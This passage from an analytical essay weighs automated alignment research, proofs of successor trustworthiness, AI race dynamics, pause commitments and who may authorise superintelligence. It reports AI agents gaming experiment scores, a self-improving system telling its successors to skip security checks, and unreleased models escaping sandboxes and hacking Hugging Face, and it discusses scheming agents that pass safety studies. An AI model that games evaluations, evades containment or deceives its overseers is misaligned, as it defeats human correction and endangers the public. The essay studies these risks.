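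The agents' top-scoring method for each of the ten faults improved the model's result on the hidden test, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety also proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

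But the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents could do so repeatedly. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, and the best of many noisy scores is usually inflated by luck. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner would on average look about 8 points better than it was. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, rather than as a direct comparison.

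The researchers caught AI agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of those agents had rerun the same method, hoping to get a better score by luck, and none of the methods the study reported as its best came from cheating. The researchers warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

A smaller experiment more closely resembled one link in the chain: Claude Sonnet 5 had to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data, and the best one brought the model's score on an automated behaviour audit to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

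That is impressive for a method using only about 2,400 training examples. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was improving the same score the researchers used to judge the result. Sonnet 5 also did not have to decide whether the audit measured the right things, or whether a model with that score was safe to release.

The August experiments covered only faults that researchers already knew how to measure. An agent cannot improve a score for a fault that nobody has noticed, and some faults may appear only when a model works on a task for days. Testing for those would take much longer than the 30-minute training runs in the main experiments. Chen and colleagues therefore expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get.

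### How AI research could mislead without sabotage

A secretly hostile AI researcher could sabotage its work, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that the chain could fail even if no agent doing the research had hidden aims.

AI agents that do safety research have to produce a safety assessment, an overall estimate of how likely the next agent is to be safe. Experiments can't measure this likelihood directly, because inferring an agent's aims from tests and combining hundreds of such findings are both fuzzy tasks. Even routine work involves similar judgements. An agent that tests another for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to set up the test and how to interpret the results.

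AI systems learn such judgements partly from human ratings, so they may learn the raters' mistakes. Reviewers may also find AI systems' errors harder to catch than those of human colleagues, both because the systems are trained on approval and because they make mistakes no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a secret test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test", which would reveal the test to the model taking it. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not check for it.

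AI can produce more research than people have time to review carefully, and some of it may depend on concepts they don't have. Errors could spread further once AI agents design the measures of safety as well as trying to improve scores on them, because a flaw in a measure would affect every later study that uses it.

Leike suggests having models replicate the most interesting results many times. This would catch flukes, but not mistakes that all the models share. Wen and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem when agents that weren't given different starting points soon settled on similar ideas.

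Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent is safe, but all depend on the same theory of how agents behave. To illustrate how much this could matter with invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance that the agent is scheming. A safe agent would pass all ten studies, while a scheming one would have a 50% chance of passing each. If the studies were independent, a scheming agent would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing them all, and ten passes would lower the probability of scheming from 20% to about 0.02%, or 1 in 4,000.

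Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is wrong, a scheming agent would pass every study. A scheming agent's chance of passing all ten rises to about 10%, and the probability that an agent with ten passes is scheming is about 2.5%. The reviewers would have underestimated the risk a hundredfold, although each study was carried out correctly. Passing a thousand more studies based on the same theory would lower the risk only to about 2.4%, while passing one more equally demanding study that did not depend on the theory would halve it.

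The last step of the argument is that alignment researchers, unlike other scientists, may not be able to correct such a mistake through later experiments. If an assessment is too optimistic, the developers may release an agent that can prevent them from correcting it.

Like the first-attempt argument, this step applies in full only to the first agent that could stop people from correcting it. If an earlier model in the chain goes wrong, developers can withdraw it and learn from the mistake, though that mistake might not resemble one they later make with the agent they can't correct.

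Human alignment research has many of the same faults, and nobody has measured how much worse AI research would be. Bowkis and colleagues propose some ways to find out. Researchers could give agents notes from finished projects not seen in training, and compare the agents' conclusions with the known results. They could also have one team hide errors in a collection of papers and see how many another team catches with AI help.

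Leike's own assessment supports part of the argument. He writes that his team spent much of 2025 working on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. He thinks AI could still do much of the research without handling such tasks, since many parts of alignment already have usable scores and people could keep making the remaining judgements.

### The handover

Conitzer objects that fully automating alignment research is almost a contradiction in terms. If people hand the work over completely, their last alignment task is to build the AI that takes it over, and everything afterwards depends on whether that AI is aligned. They would therefore still have to align one very important machine themselves, and Conitzer doubts that they could do this well with so little idea of what might follow.

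The objection is strong against a complete handover, but Carlsmith's proposal does not require one. He distinguishes between having an AI that can do alignment research as well as top experts and reaching a point where people no longer contribute anything to its safety. For example, people could let such an AI work without their approval at each step and intervene when they noticed a problem.

Conitzer doubts that this supervision would mean much during rapid self-improvement. He compares it to a judge deciding whether to grant bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, people will find it much harder to overrule a superhuman AI that says its successor is safe. The handover could then happen gradually, without anyone deciding on it, as people stop rejecting the AI's recommendations. He still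 thinks some automated alignment research would be better than none if companies start the process anyway, but he calls relying on it a "Hail Mary".

### Whether a system can prove its successor trustworthy

One idea for making the chain secure is to have each system prove mathematically that the next is trustworthy. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied this idea in a report that MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises. A system can't predict everything a more intelligent successor will do, just as a spectator can't predict a stronger chess player's moves, so it has to rely on a general argument.

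*MIRI Technical Research Agenda* gives the natural argument that a successor system's reasoning is sound because it reasons in much the same way as the present system, whose reasoning is sound. But a system of formal logic cannot safely assume that its own reasoning is sound. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system capable of ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

Martin Löb proved a related theorem. If a system can prove the sentence "if I can prove this claim, then the claim is true", it can also prove the claim itself. A system that trusted all its own proofs would have to accept this sentence even for the claim that 0 = 1. It could then prove that 0 = 1, and none of its proofs would be reliable. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts it, a proof system can't trust itself "except when it already knows the answer".

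A system can sometimes prove that a weaker system is sound, but in a chain built this way, each system would be able to prove less than the one before it. Mathematicians have found ways around the problem in special cases. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes endless sequences of agents in which each can justify switching on the next and all stay at or above a fixed level of deductive power. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that an agent that trusts its successors without a reason may put off a task forever if it always expects to do it later.

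These results rule out one kind of certainty, but they don't show that an AI can never have good reason to trust its successor. Fallenstein and Soares thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, and today's developers rely on tests and probabilities. Some of the logical obstacles also appear in early systems for reasoning about probabilities. But *Formalizing the presumption of independence* says it is plausible that a system that weighs arguments without requiring proof could trust itself.

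Another way to avoid the problem is to keep the checker separate from the system that changes. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes requiring a program to supply a proof with each change it makes to itself. Developers could keep the proof checker fixed and simple, like Lean's small kernel, while the program grew more capable. This would help with any property people could state exactly.

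Greater intelligence would not help a checker decide in general whether a change makes a system better. Moser, Frolov and colleagues prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) that no automatic checker can approve every improvement and nothing else. They suppose that a checker always answers yes or no, then construct a program that runs the checker on the program's own code. The program performs badly if the checker approves it and well if the checker rejects it, so the checker is wrong in both cases.

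A checker that rejected every change would be perfectly safe, but the system would never improve. If developers restrict the problem to a fixed set of tests with a time limit, a checker can reliably find changes that raise the test score. But Moser and colleagues construct a series of changes in which the score rises every time while the system's true performance gets worse. The theorem does not show how often this would happen in practice.

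*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI system passed a fault on to its successors. The system could rewrite both its working instructions and its procedure for improving them. When researchers gave it some tasks involving websites with unverified security certificates, it added a standing instruction to skip the security check. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on tasks without unverified certificates.

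### Making people more intelligent first

Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the development of more powerful AI. He favours using the time to produce people considerably more intelligent than today's best scientists, rather than automating the research. His reason is that engineers must recognise a flawed plan before they try it, as the first-attempt argument holds, and he thinks today's researchers cannot do this reliably. He also thinks AI cannot make up for this, because people who cannot tell good alignment research from bad cannot train a machine to produce good research.

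Because enhanced people would still be human, they might have roughly human values without anyone having to work out how to instil them, which would be a large advantage over AI researchers. Carlsmith considers this the main attraction of enhancement, which he sees as one of the options left if neither ordinary people nor AI researchers of human ability can solve the problem.

Embryo selection is the best-understood biological route to more intelligent humans. In vitro fertilisation produces several embryos, and a laboratory tests their genes to predict which would become the most intelligent child. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos could add at most about 11.5 IQ points, and the best of a hundred about 19. These limits assume a nearly perfect genetic prediction. If the prediction had a correlation of only 0.3 with the genetic differences that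 affect intelligence, choosing the best of ten would add about 3.5 points.

Repeating the selection would have a larger effect. Scientists might grow eggs and sperm from an embryo's stem cells, combine them into new embryos, and go through several generations in the laboratory before any child is born. They might also edit the genes of an embryo or an adult. Both methods are difficult because thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly. In adults, editing would also come too late for variants that act while the brain is developing.

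Other proposals rely on machines. Brain implants have helped paralysed people communicate, but that is a long way from making a healthy scientist better at research. Carlsmith mentions whole brain emulation, or copying a person's brain into a computer in enough detail for the copy to think as the person does. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring map alone would not be enough to make a working copy.

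The most serious practical objection to enhancing humans is that it would take too long. A child born in 2028 after embryo selection would turn 25 in 2053, whereas some AI researchers expect superintelligence within a few years. Enhancing adults would be quicker, but nobody knows how to do it. Without a quick method, the proposal depends on companies and governments holding AI back for decades.

Enhancing humans also raises ethical objections. A child can't consent to an experiment on its genes, and may suffer unforeseen side effects. Edits to an embryo can pass to later generations, who can't consent either. If enhancement were expensive, it might give rich families an inherited advantage. Children conceived to solve a particular problem might not be free to refuse the job. A copied brain might be conscious, and whoever owned the computer could duplicate, pause or delete it.

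Even if enhancement worked, modest gains might not produce the researchers Yudkowsky wants, who would have better judgement than anyone has now. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 1 person in 740 scores above 145. Raising everyone in a group by 15 points would increase that to about 1 in 44. Having 17 times as many people at that level would be very useful, but such people already exist and have not solved the problem. Nobody knows how much enhancement would be needed to produce the judgement Yudkowsky wants, or whether a higher IQ would provide it.

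More intelligent builders might find a safe design sooner, but they might also build an unsafe superintelligence sooner, especially if rival companies employed them. Intelligence contributes to competence, but builders must also be reliable to be trusted. The managers who overruled the engineers before the *Challenger* launch, for example, were already intelligent enough to understand the warning about the seals.

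People would also have to trust enhanced researchers who understood the subject better than they did, a milder version of the problem with machines. People would know much more about these researchers' motives than about a machine's, having watched them grow up with human needs and feelings. They would have less reason to trust someone whose mind had changed drastically, and even less to trust a copy of a person's mind running on a computer.

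Carlsmith supports cautious and ethical work on human enhancement, but worries that it would require too long a delay if AI advances quickly. He thinks automated alignment research could still be useful in that case. If it produced good evidence that neither human nor AI researchers could make a superintelligence safe, companies and governments would have a stronger reason to wait.

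## Whether the builders would act on what they know, and who may authorise them

Evidence that a machine is unsafe matters only if its builders act on it. They might know about the danger and go ahead anyway because they expect a rival to. In November 2026 Conitzer used a simple two-player game to work out when that expectation is a good reason to go ahead.

### When a race makes sense

Each player chooses whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting gains a player 1 and does expected damage r to both players. If neither starts, both score 0. Suppose first that the risks add up, so that two starts cost each player 2r. One player's scores are then:

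| Damage r | Only this player starts | Only the other starts | Both start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 1/2 |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | −3/4 | −1/2 |
| 3/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | −2 |

When r is 1/4, both players start, and both do better than if neither had. When r is 3/4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Starting still raises a player's own score by 1/4 whatever the other does, so both start and each scores −1/2, when each would have scored 0 if neither had started.

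When r is 3/2, starting lowers a player's own score by 1/2 whatever the other does. Even a player who is certain that the rival will start should hold back, since joining in would lower their score from −3/2 to −2. Conitzer says most people at the October meeting he attended would put r much higher than 3/2. In general, the race benefits both players if r is below 1/2, puts them in a dilemma if r is between 1/2 and 1, and makes no sense for either if r is above 1.

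Conitzer then considers the opposite extreme, in which a second start adds no danger because recursive self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. With r at 3/2, a player who starts scores −1/2 whatever the other does. A player who holds back scores 0 if the other does too, but −3/2 if the other starts.

This game has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither player could do better by changing only their own choice. In one, neither starts, and in the other, both start, although both would be better off if neither did. "They will do it anyway" is now a good reason to join in, because the damage will happen regardless and the player who joins at least gets the benefit. A player doesn't have to be sure that the other will start. The expected payoff from holding back is −3/2 times the probability that the other starts, so starting is better once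 that probability exceeds one third. If r were 10, the probability would have to exceed 90%.

Conitzer compares AI companies to neighbours in a two-apartment house that may be extremely flammable. Either would give up candles if they lived there alone, but if one is going to light candles anyway, the other loses nothing by doing the same. He thinks people would most likely get into this situation out of habit, if they had safely lit tiny candles for years and the shops suddenly sold only very large ones. AI companies are similarly used to everyone pressing ahead, but he thinks they should be able to coordinate on the safer choice.

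The truth probably lies between the two extremes. If r is 3/2 and a second start adds half as much danger as the first, joining a rival gains 1 and loses 3/4, so joining is still worthwhile. If the second start adds more than two-thirds as much, it isn't. A company that cites a rival as its reason for starting therefore has to show that its own attempt would add little danger. That is plausible if the danger comes from something all such machines share, but much less so if it depends on how carefully each company works, because a second company could then have an accident of its own.

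The game also assumes that a player gains the same from starting whether or not the other player starts. But a company that expects to be ruined if a rival succeeds alone would gain more from starting if the rival did too, and so would a country that fears a hostile rival. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American companies and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead.

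Another simplification is that both players agree on r. In reality each company makes its own estimate, and the most optimistic company decides for everybody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse. If ten companies each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it was safe to start, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 65%.

### Promises to pause

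In 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy of pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause regardless of what other developers did. Four months later it wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

This is sensible in the prisoner's dilemma or the flammable house, where a player gains little or nothing by holding back alone, but not when starting hurts the player who starts regardless of what others do. Anthropic's position therefore depends on a judgement that its work adds more benefit than harm, at least while others continue. The company also argues that pausing alone would mainly change which company was in front, and that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

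The new offer is weaker than the old commitment, because nobody can yet meet its conditions. Several well-funded companies in different countries would have to stop, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had. Anthropic points out that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that whoever secretly continued could take the lead. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Countries have reached such agreements on some weapons, but building the inspection systems and the trust took decades.

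Even imperfect verification would help. In the version of the game where risks do not add up and r is 3/2, a player who thinks there is a 40% chance that the other will start should start. If inspections lower that estimate to 20%, the player should hold back.

Many people at the companies say they want such a system. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a July letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone (quoted in Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*).

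OpenAI had already allowed for that pressure in its own rules. In its 2025 safety framework update, it stated that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). The release of one dangerous system would give a company no reason to relax its rules if it thought a second would add to the danger.

In November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, and show that they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to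 a company that broke the rules.

They suggested perplexity as a shared measure of progress. But reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable while hardly changing its perplexity, as the earlier comparison of GPT-4o and o3 showed. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still build the machine the limit was meant to prevent. OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is closer to the real concern but harder to measure.

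### What the companies have done

Conduct is better evidence of reliability than promises, especially when it costs money. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped a training sandbox.

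OpenAI then tightened its requirements. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argued that developers should have to document their safety argument before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI said it was still working towards the full version, a safety case like those for aircraft and nuclear plants. By November it had described safeguards for every stage from training to release in *Managing frontier AI risk*, and said that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra was one result of those requirements.

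These decisions show that a leading company will sometimes stop without waiting for its rivals. But OpenAI made them after models had escaped, so they are better evidence that it responds to incidents than that it would act on a warning. The pauses were also temporary, and OpenAI decided for itself when to resume. Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

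Researchers and other employees at Anthropic and OpenAI said they feared that executives would put profit before safety, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Mills drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They reported that many staff no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models.

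Although the sources are anonymous and nobody has counted how many employees agree with them, they know things that outsiders don't. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

Some insiders favour keeping the strongest models inside the companies. This would protect the public from misuse, but it would do little to slow recursive self-improvement, because a company uses its existing models to help build the next one. A company could therefore withhold every dangerous product and still reach the point where AI drives its own development. Anthropic's spokesperson also said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". Decisions about training and internal use are therefore better evidence of whether builders would act on what they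 know than decisions about release.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees may be the people best placed to notice that a company is ignoring a danger, so it matters whether they can speak up. In a 2024 letter quoted by The Hill, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, argued that without effective government oversight of AI companies, employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable".

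On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. He said talking to METR was his job.

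Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to inform an evaluator. Companies have good reasons to protect some information, including methods that would help others build dangerous systems.

But the effect on other employees does not depend on who is right. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. A company could lose most of its warnings this way without intending to. Suppose each of ten employees who notice a serious problem would normally have a 30% chance of reporting it, and fear of dismissal cuts that to 5%. The chance that at least one of them reports it falls from 97% to 40%.

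### Careful builders at the frontier

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started a competitor partly over safety concerns. The main argument for doing so is that somebody will build very powerful AI anyway, so it is better if careful people are among the first. They can study the strongest models, show others what good practice looks like, and advise governments from experience. A company that fell far behind would lose these advantages.

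The argument holds only if the careful company reduces the danger by more than its participation increases it. Suppose a careless company that builds the first superintelligence has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careful one has a 10% chance. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 20%. If it competes and has an even chance of winning, the risk falls to 15%. But more competition may make both companies hurry. If that raises both risks by more than a third, the overall risk is higher than if the careful company had stayed out.

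Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is some evidence of the benefit. In April 2026, when the company found that the model was unusually good at hacking, it restricted access and let selected organisations use the model early so that they could repair their software. In the first weeks the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. A less careful company with the same lead might have sold the model to everyone at once. But Anthropic was ahead at the time and was limiting a release, so the decision is weaker evidence of whether it would stop training if a rival were about to overtake it.

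Critics think the competition has already changed Anthropic. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause alone. Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark signed, and by 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

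Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, made a similar accusation when he resigned from Anthropic in September. Conitzer quotes him as writing that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, objects to fully autonomous self-improvement itself, so it would matter little to him which company did it. He calls it "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity" in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026).

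A statement with many eminent signatures is weak evidence about how a company behaves internally. The accusation of inconsistency is also less damaging than it sounds, because someone in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely want the race to stop and still run in it. But the critics do show that the argument has no built-in limit, since it justifies each further step as long as somebody less careful is close behind, and somebody nearly always is. OpenAI's founders also wanted a counterweight to Google, so the same reasoning has already produced two competitors.

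Amodei has acknowledged the problem. In a January 2026 essay, in a passage Lockwood quotes, he wrote that the intensity of the commercial race would make it increasingly hard to focus on the risks of autonomous AI, and that "the only solution is legislation". Quartz summarised his thesis this way: nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down. The financial stakes have since grown. By July about 40% of the American stock market depended on expectations about AI, according to Axios, and in November Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. Executives who want to stop would now have to answer to more people.

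### Knowing best and being in charge

Conitzer's game includes only players who can start recursive self-improvement. Suppose a bystander shares the damage but gets none of the benefit. When r is 1/4, the race leaves each player 1/2 better off and the bystander 1/2 worse off. Real bystanders would probably share some of the benefits, such as new medicines. But nobody has asked them whether they accept the exchange, and even perfectly reliable builders would need the right to accept it on their behalf.

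David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) gives a reason to doubt that the builders should decide because they know the most about AI. Estlund, a philosopher, accepts that some people know better than others what should be done, but he calls it the expert/boss fallacy to infer that they should therefore have power. To someone who claims power on those grounds, he thinks one can reply: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A nutritionist may know exactly what her neighbour ought to eat, but this gives her no right to control his kitchen.

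Estlund has a further reason for applying this to politics. He holds that one person can have legitimate power over others only if it has a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view. Reasonable people disagree about who the experts are, and even when they agree that someone is well informed, they may suspect that person of biases nobody has yet identified. So a claim to rule based on superior knowledge fails his test even if the knowledge is real.

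Suppose the engineers at a company correctly calculate that their superintelligence has a 1% chance of killing everyone and a 99% chance of curing most diseases. People who understand these odds could still disagree about whether to take the gamble. A healthy parent of young children might refuse, while someone with an incurable illness might accept at once. If the engineers go ahead, they impose their own attitude to risk on both.

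The company might object that Estlund is writing about the right to command and use force, whereas a company that builds a machine commands no one and only does something risky, as people do all the time. Every driver slightly endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it, and nobody could drive if each pedestrian had a veto.

So imposing a risk can't always require the consent of everyone exposed to it. But the risks of driving are acceptable because most people who bear them also benefit from roads, elected governments set the speed limits and can change them, and injured people can claim compensation. If a superintelligence escaped control, nobody would be able to pay compensation, and there might be no survivors to receive it. No one could avoid the risk by staying at home, either. The case for requiring some form of public permission is therefore much stronger for superintelligence than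 for driving, even though individual vetoes are impractical for both.

Estlund also describes a situation in which refusing consent doesn't count. After a plane crash, a flight attendant starts directing passengers to help the injured. A passenger who refuses to accept her direction would be acting wrongly, so Estlund thinks she has authority over him anyway. Builders might argue similarly that it would be wrong to refuse a technology that could save millions of lives. About 60 million people die each year, and if superintelligence could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to about six million preventable deaths.

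That is a serious loss, and people who support a ban are imposing it on others who might prefer the gamble. But a 1% risk of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A year's delay would prevent far more deaths than it caused if it removed that whole risk, but fewer if it removed only a twentieth of it. Well-informed people disagree widely about these numbers, so it is hard to call either choice plainly wrong, and the flight attendant's kind of authority depends on refusal being plainly wrong.

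### What to leave to experts

Passengers would be less safe if they voted on the thickness of an aircraft's wings. The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that people have a right not to be subject to important political decisions that others make incompetently or in bad faith. An election in which most voters know little about AI could violate that right.

If one accepts Brennan's principle for any decision that endangers the public, it applies to companies' decisions too. The test is whether the people making the decision are competent to make it, and nobody has yet shown that they can judge a superintelligence or build one safely. Distrusting voters for their lack of knowledge is therefore not automatically a reason to prefer the builders, who know much more about AI but perhaps still not enough.

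A more workable arrangement is for elected bodies to decide how much risk to accept and for what purpose, and for experts to judge whether a particular system stays within that limit. Aviation works roughly like this. It depends on experts who can refuse approval without harming their employer. The American regulator had delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own staff. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators strongly criticised the delegation, though it was only one of the causes.

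In its 2023 statement *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI wrote that the world's population should decide democratically on the limits and default behaviour of AI systems, but admitted that it did not know how to design a process for this. In its November 2026 proposal, it again said that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but did not name a body that could make the decision.

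### What people say they want

Surveys can show whether the builders could reasonably assume they already have permission, although surveys cannot grant it. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 for *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert-Level and Superhuman AI*, and 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

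The institute campaigns for restrictions, and the 64% combines people who want to wait with people who want a permanent ban. Waiting for proof of safety also seems to have no downside unless the question mentions what people might lose in the meantime. Gallup (2025) included a trade-off when it surveyed 3,128 American adults in spring that year. Of these, 80% said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, and 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible. Because the question covered data security, a much more ordinary concern than superintelligence, the result is evidence of a general preference for caution and not of support for a ban.

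People who work on AI are more hopeful about it than the public is, but almost as keen on regulation. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024 and published the results in 2025 in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. It found that 56% of the experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Yet 56% of the experts and 58% of the public worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

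*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, with answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. The survey dates from late 2023, about 15% of the people contacted took part, and skill at AI research does not make anyone good at forecasting.

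Britain's Health and Safety Executive says an industry should not normally expose the public to a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year. A 5% risk spread evenly over 50 years would be about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times that limit. The comparison is rough because the survey answer also covers outcomes other than death, but a typical AI researcher's estimate is clearly above the range that regulators treat as negligible.

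The same researchers were divided on whether slower progress would be better. Grace and colleagues asked them what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change affected all projects equally. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. There was no majority for slowing down, even though the assumption removes the fear of falling behind, which is the main obstacle in Conitzer's dilemma. Opinion may have changed a good deal since then, because the researchers answered before AI had noticeably started to speed up its own development.

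### Statements, bills and audits

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the political strategist Steve Bannon signed it, and it eventually gained more than 100,000 signatures.

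The statement requires both scientific consensus, which would bear on whether people are competent to build the machine, and public support, which would bear on whether they are entitled to. This makes it more demanding than most proposals, but it leaves open how to measure either one. Researchers might also struggle to reach a consensus on a machine that nobody is allowed to build. They could study weaker systems, but Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with their critics about whether those results would carry over.

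In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to turn the idea into law. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover systems already in use. In November, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. Legislators would have to choose which of several meanings of the term to adopt. A ban only on research done entirely by AI would let companies keep a few people involved while progress accelerated by itself.

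The laws American states have passed are much milder. California's, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's takes effect in January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, which is less than a day's revenue for any company it covers.

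Illinois went further in July 2026 with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). This would make outside review less dependent on a company's permission. That dependence was a weakness of METR's work at Anthropic. But the audits begin only in 2028. Also, if a company is making two years of progress in one, each annual audit would have to cover about as much progress as an audit every two years would have covered before.

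In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that AI moves faster than political institutions. He compares lawmakers' difficulty to that of Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. This mismatch is a good reason for governments to agree in advance on what would trigger a pause, but not for letting companies decide alone, because the companies set the pace that makes lawmakers look slow.

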